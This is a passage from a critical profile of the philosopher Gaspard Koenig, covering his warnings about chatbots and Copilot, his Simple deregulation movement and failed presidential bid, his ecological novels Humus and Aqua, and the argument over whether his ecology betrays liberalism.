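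Koenig was at least as alarmed by chatbots themselves as the signatories were. In the column he called them a "cognitive nuclear bomb" and wanted governments to intervene quickly, because he feared that the idea of truth would disintegrate. He had asked ChatGPT who Gaspard Koenig was and received an answer that was only partly right throughout. He complained that nobody could prove, refute or explain what it produced.

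A few months later, while working on a book about philosophers and the earth, he asked ChatGPT for philosophical remarks on compost. It gave him a splendid quotation attributed to the fourth book of Rousseau's *Emile*, but he read the whole volume and found nothing like it. When he complained, ChatGPT apologised, which he explained by saying that "pardon" was the most likely word to follow a message pointing out an error. He called ChatGPT the anti-Wikipedia, a store of knowledge without sources. The story shows how easily an invented quotation could enter circulation. It also weakens his claim that nobody can refute a chatbot, since he refuted this one by checking Rousseau's text.

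### Copilot

Koenig's column about Microsoft's Copilot dates from the week of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. He had put off updating Word for months to finish the draft of a novel first. In Worldcrunch's translation, he describes the chatbot as a multicoloured fly that stuck to every line. Microsoft was also raising the subscription price to pay for Copilot, and he suspected that the company would train its AI on his texts.

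Koenig argues that writers acquire a style through the menial part of their work, by removing repetitions, worrying over commas and abandoning bad drafts. He is answering the common assumption that AI will take over the menial part of a job and leave people the inspired part. He calls Copilot "the Waze of thought", after the navigation app, and says it leads writers back to familiar ideas and reduces them to a statistical average.

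In the column, Koenig also answers the point he had avoided in 2016. Curto Millet was right that nothing stops a person from asking for something unfamiliar, but Koenig now argues that people who stop exercising free will eventually lose it, so after a while they may not think to ask.

### Does the argument need machines to be stupid?

Two of Koenig's claims about AI now look dated. The first, which he made in 2019, in 2023 and again in the Copilot column, is that machines only correlate. He told Napreenko that a child who sees one cat recognises cats for life, while a program needs millions of pictures and never reasons. The second concerns sources. He conceded in spring 2023 that chatbots could cite some on request, though only "probable" ones. Many chatbots now search the web and link to the pages they find. Those pages may not support the answer, but the anti-Wikipedia he described in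 2023 was one stage of the technology.

The claim about correlation partly describes how developers build these systems. They first train a language model to predict the most likely continuation of a text, as La Vie des idées (2026) explains in a review of a book by the philosopher Thibaut Giraud. But Koenig drew the wrong conclusion from this. In *Et l’IA créa*, Doan (2026) disagrees with people who conclude from the statistical training that AI is only "frozen knowledge", and points to new models that solve mathematical puzzles.

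Mathematics weakens Koenig's complaint that nobody can prove or refute what an AI produces. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in a formal language that a computer can check line by line. By late 2026 AI systems were also proving theorems that mathematicians had left open. Averaging what other people have already written would not produce such results. Finding the proofs takes reasoning, though they are weak evidence about whether AI can do causal science, because mathematics does not study causes.

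Koenig's argument about autonomy survives this, and is in one respect stronger for it. He worries about what happens to people when they hand over their choices, and they have more reason to do so when the machine is good. SKEMA's *Conference of Gaspard Koenig* (2020) announced that his January 2020 talk at the French business school would concern how people erode their critical judgement by blindly following recommendations for films and routes. That concern does not depend on how the software works. Users of a chatbot that invents quotations have a reason to read Rousseau for themselves, but they lose that reason if the chatbot is nearly always right. The weaker parts of his case are the prediction of a science without theories and the charge that Copilot can offer a writer only the ideas of the herd.

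Koenig's argument depends on whether people who delegate their judgement really lose it. He cites neurological studies of drivers who follow an app all day and suffer atrophy in the part of the brain responsible for decisions, but he does not name them. The worry is very old. In La Grande Conversation's *Aux miroirs de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), the philosopher Anne Alombert recalls that Plato was already asking in the *Phaedrus* what writing would do to human memory. Writing did change how people remember, and few would now give it up to get the older kind of memory back. Koenig would have to show that judgement differs from memory in this respect, and that a better tool cannot make up for its loss.

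## Why did he turn to electoral politics, rural fiction and ecology?

Koenig told the newspaper Ouest-France that he wanted to disconnect after a journey devoted to artificial intelligence and speed. In June 2020 he set out from Bordeaux on a grey Spanish mare with ten kilos of luggage, retracing the route of Michel de Montaigne, the essayist who rode to Italy in 1580. He reached Rome in November. The ride gave Koenig a political cause. It also led him to settle in the part of Normandy where he had trained for it, and he later set his novels there.

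### The ride to Rome

Koenig told the story in *Notre vagabonde liberté* ("Our Vagabond Liberty"), published in September 2021. Simple, the political movement he founded after his return, includes his interviews from that year in its collection of press cuttings, *Revue de Presse*. He called the ride an intense experience of freedom. A rider needs no licence or insurance, can choose whether to wear a helmet, and has nobody else to blame if things go wrong.

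He ate with his hosts almost every evening. Whatever their background, they complained about forms and rules, and he says he never heard President Emmanuel Macron's name. Farmers told him how much time they spent on paperwork. One host in the Vosges said earlier generations had lived harder but freer lives.

Koenig's hosts were not a representative sample of the French. People with room for a stranger and a horse are likely to own land or run a small business, and such people have more forms to fill in than most. He also rode between two lockdowns, in a year when the French had to sign a certificate to leave home. And he was already receptive to complaints about bureaucracy, since GenerationLibre had published proposals on excessive regulation before his trip.

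### Simple

In May 2021 Koenig launched Simple, a citizens' movement with a website where people could describe the rules that got in their way. He spent the summer on a fifteen-stage tour of France, and by late August the site had about 2,000 accounts. A mason complained that scaffolding must stand within 20 centimetres of the wall, even when the stone is irregular. A parent wanted to fit door handles too high for the children to reach and found that the law forbids it.

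The mayor of La Guerche-sur-l'Aubois, a town of 3,300 people, had a more serious problem. A law of July 2010 required the town to insulate its large public buildings by January 2020, but the government did not issue the decree applying it until May 2017. The work would cost €1 million, and the town had an annual budget of €3.5 million, half of which went to staff.

Koenig argued that complex rules are unjust as well as irritating. Large companies have legal departments to handle the rules, which also keep competitors out, while small firms and benefit claimants have to deal with them alone. This argument extended his earlier campaign against rents and let him appeal to the left. He began to cite the anarchist anthropologist David Graeber as often as the liberal Benjamin Constant, and he wrote Simple's manifesto with Nicolas Gardères, a libertarian lawyer who belonged to the Green party.

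Simple's main proposal was to divide the number of legal norms by a hundred. Koenig named the project after Jean-Étienne-Marie Portalis, who helped turn a mass of old French law into Napoleon's Civil Code. The Conseil d'État had counted 84,619 articles of legislation and 233,048 of regulation. According to the magazine L'Obs, Koenig and Gardères wanted to reduce about 75,000 principles in the legal codes to 5,000. The figure of a hundred was more a slogan than a calculation, since that would be a cut by a factor of 15, or about 64 if measured against all 317,667 articles.

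Short laws also leave more for judges to decide, and people with good lawyers do well in court too. Koenig hoped mediation would keep many disputes out of court, and he accepted that people would bear more risk themselves. For example, someone who hit their head on a beam 1.92 metres from the floor, instead of the regulation two metres, could no longer sue whoever had put it there.

### The presidential bid

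By October 2021 Simple was a registered party. Koenig announced that winter that he would run for president, in a speech at Montilly-sur-Noireau, a Norman village. In *Déclaration de candidature*, Koenig sets out five reforms:

- French law would fit into a single volume, rewritten in two years and sent to every citizen.
- Local authorities could merge or split as they liked, and raise their own taxes to pay for the powers they took over.
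- Every adult would receive a universal income.
- People would own their personal data.
- Animals and ecosystems would have legal rights, and France would give up the most intensive livestock farming.

His proposals for a universal income and data ownership came from GenerationLibre. His proposal to give rights to living things shows that he had begun to take up ecology before his campaign failed. He told his audience that electing a president by popular vote concentrates power in one person and does little for liberty, and he promised to be a restrained president.

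He did not make it onto the ballot. A candidate for the French presidency needs the signatures of 500 elected officials, most of whom are mayors. According to a bill in the Assemblée nationale, the signatures must come from at least thirty departments or overseas territories, with no more than fifty from any one. Since a 2016 reform, the Constitutional Council has published every signatory's name, which can put off mayors who don't want to annoy local voters.

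Koenig collected 107 signatures, according to Le Courrier de Guadeloupe's *64 nommés et 12 présidentiables*. The Socialist candidate, Anne Hidalgo, had 1,440, and the Green, Yannick Jadot, had 712. In *Présidentielle 2022* (2022), Le Courrier de Guadeloupe lists him among five people who passed 100 signatures but fell short of 500, and adds that none of them was a joke candidate. Very few mayors signed for him, although he had spent a summer listening to them and had promised them more power than any recent president had.

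Koenig then gave up politics. In *Nature et liberté en 2050* (2026), his 2024 talk at the Institut Diderot, he says that he tried a party after his think tank failed to get anyone to adopt its policies, and that the party did not work either. He had judged GenerationLibre's campaign for basic income less harshly in 2016. He concluded that politics requires full commitment, and that he would do more good by writing novels that informed other people and gave them something to imagine.

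### *Humus* and *Aqua*

The idea for the first of these novels came to Koenig in his garden. According to *Ploughman of the Earth* (2025), an essay on his work, he noticed how many kinds of worm there were while digging, and became fascinated by their part in making soil.

*Humus* (2023) follows two agronomy students who share this fascination and want to repair the damage farming has done. Arthur, who comes from a comfortable family, moves to Normandy to revive a family field that pesticides have ruined. Kevin, the son of farm labourers, founds a start-up that uses worms to turn waste into compost, and becomes a star of green capitalism. Arthur finds that neither the soil nor his neighbours respond as he had hoped, and he drifts towards radical politics. Kevin's company has to promise investors more than the worms can do. Koenig knew both worlds because he had moved to the country and had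 interviewed entrepreneurs for his book on AI.

The novel won two French literary prizes, the Interallié and the Jean Giono. Its English title, *Lowly Creatures*, almost certainly alludes to Charles Darwin's last book, which was about earthworms. Darwin doubted whether many other animals had played as important a part in history as "these lowly organised creatures".

Koenig decided to follow *Humus* with novels on water, fire and air. *Aqua* (2026), the second of the four, is about Martin Jobard, a Paris civil servant who returns to his Norman village to modernise the water supply. Maria, who keeps the grocery, defends the traditional spring. *Hydrological metaphors and social negotiation processes*, an essay on the book, describes its opening with a single falling raindrop and the floods and droughts that then put the village under pressure. L'Express, which interviewed Koenig that January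 in Le Fol's *Gaspard Koenig : "Il n'y a plus d'eau pure, nulle part"* (2026), compared the novel to a modern version of *Manon des sources*, Marcel Pagnol's story of a quarrel over a Provençal spring, with joint municipal authorities.

Koenig had already discussed the same choice in his 2024 talk. He took it from Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources. When water runs short, an authority can lay more pipes, or the users can agree among themselves who may draw water and when. Farmers in the irrigated plains of Spain relied on such agreements for about a thousand years. Koenig grants that their method was sometimes less efficient, but it lasted. The library summary of *Aqua* also mentions the citizens' apathy, which is a difficulty for this idea because a commons works only if people take part in running it.

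### Three apple trees

*Agrophilosophie* (2024) is Koenig's book on philosophers and the earth, for which he had asked ChatGPT about compost. In it, he describes working a hectare of land in Normandy and asking the philosophers for advice. The France Inter radio programme *L'agrophilosophie avec Gaspard Koenig et Monique Mosser* (2025) covered his four kinds of garden: the orchard, the vegetable plot, the fallow land and the pleasure garden.

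In his talk a month after the book appeared, Koenig used three philosophers' apple trees to show how ecology affects liberal thought. The first belongs to Saint Augustine, who confessed to stealing fruit as a boy and was most ashamed of having enjoyed it. Koenig replies that fruit tastes good so that animals will eat it and spread the seeds. He therefore rejects an ecology based on guilt, and even the word "sobriety".

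John Locke argued that a person who picks an apple comes to own it, because picking is work. Koenig points out that worms, bacteria and bees worked on the apple too, so it is unclear why the picker should own all of it. This is a weak argument about ownership, since bees have no claim to the apple and their help gives no other person a better title to it. He is more persuasive when he questions the owner's right to destroy. A field's soil may have taken a thousand years to form, and he thinks few people believe that the owner may ruin it at will. Locke might have agreed, because he wrote that God made nothing for people "to spoil or destroy".

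The argument is also hard to reconcile with Koenig's own case for data ownership, because he now says much the same thing about apples as Bellanger had said about data.

His third tree is the wild apple of Henry David Thoreau, the American writer who went to jail rather than pay tax to a state that tolerated slavery. Thoreau thought the fruit tasted sour only to people who had not spent the day outdoors. Koenig sees wild nature as a place outside society from which people can judge its laws, and he uses this idea to explain why environmental activists practise civil disobedience.

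### Journalism

Koenig has written for newspapers and magazines throughout these changes. He reported for the weekly Le Point on freedom in practice: basic income in Brazil, microcredit in Peru, open prisons in Finland and democracy in Switzerland. He now avoids flying, which makes such assignments harder.

He has written a regular column for the business daily Les Echos. In September 2021 he used it to argue that bureaucracy was France's main problem. *Ploughman of the Earth* still describes him as a columnist there in August 2025, the latest confirmed date for the column. Worldcrunch has translated his columns on Stoicism, the excessive power of French presidents and a strike by Paris refuse collectors. He also writes occasional articles elsewhere, such as *Faut-il restreindre les libertés pour sauver la planète ?* (2024) in *Philosophie magazine*, on how the constraints of nature could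 help to set people free.

### Is he still a liberal?

Liberals and ecologists have long distrusted each other. Koenig recalls that Karl Popper, the philosopher of the open society, came to detest the German Greens in the 1980s. But he finds support among early liberals. John Stuart Mill thought an economy could stop growing and still be a good one, and Alexis de Tocqueville mourned the forests of Michigan before settlers had felled them.

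In a June 2026 article in Atlantico, which describes itself as a liberal-conservative outlet, the essayist Thomas Lepeltier accused Koenig of betraying liberalism. In the published summary of *Gaspard Kœnig ou la trahison du libéralisme* (2026), Lepeltier charges that Koenig turns his back on modernity by tying liberalism to ecologism, and that he unknowingly opens the way to a poorer and less free society.

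Koenig insists that he remains a liberal. Worldcrunch describes his idea of liberty as rooted in responsibility, interdependence, and a sense of belonging to nature and society. Responsibility was already the theme of Simple, whose supporters were expected to trust their own judgement and accept the risk. The apple illustrates interdependence, since nobody is free without soil, water and insects. By belonging he means being part of a place that people help to govern. He wants democracy to move down to "bioregions", areas that share a landscape and a food supply, because people who depend on the local water have a reason to keep it clean.

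He and Lepeltier disagree first about wealth. Koenig denies that he wants the economy to shrink, and cites French trials in which farming with few or no chemicals gave yields comparable to today's. He also defends the market, because it lets people deal with each other by exchange instead of force, and wants it to put a price on soil and ecosystems. But he calls pursuing growth regardless of the consequences a mistake, and would accept Mill's stationary economy. A society that stops growing will eventually be poorer than one that continues, unless the growing society destroys the land it lives on. Koenig thinks this will happen and dismisses the hope that technology can prevent it as ridiculous, but he doesn't argue the point at length. If technology can prevent it, Lepeltier's charge about modernity is hard to answer.

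Koenig rejects both a green dictatorship and central planning, for Hayek's reasons, though he says he would give a brilliant state plan a chance. Yet his own example of a good rule is severe. In two lines, the law could ban chemical inputs and deep ploughing from a set date, and then drop the detailed rules about hedges. He calls this a thought experiment, and observes that a simple rule binds people more tightly than a complicated one because it has no loopholes for insiders to exploit. In 2021 he had offered simplification to farmers and mayors as relief, but a law like this would give no relief to a mayor who could not afford to insulate the town hall.

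Even the local democracy Koenig prefers limits freedom. He praises village water rules because all the users watch one another, so hardly anyone can rebel. In *On Liberty*, Mill warned against this kind of pressure, arguing that neighbours and custom can oppress a person more thoroughly than officials do because they leave fewer ways to escape. Koenig used to want a distant state that would protect individuals and let them live as they liked, and he has not explained what would protect a villager who disagrees with the village.
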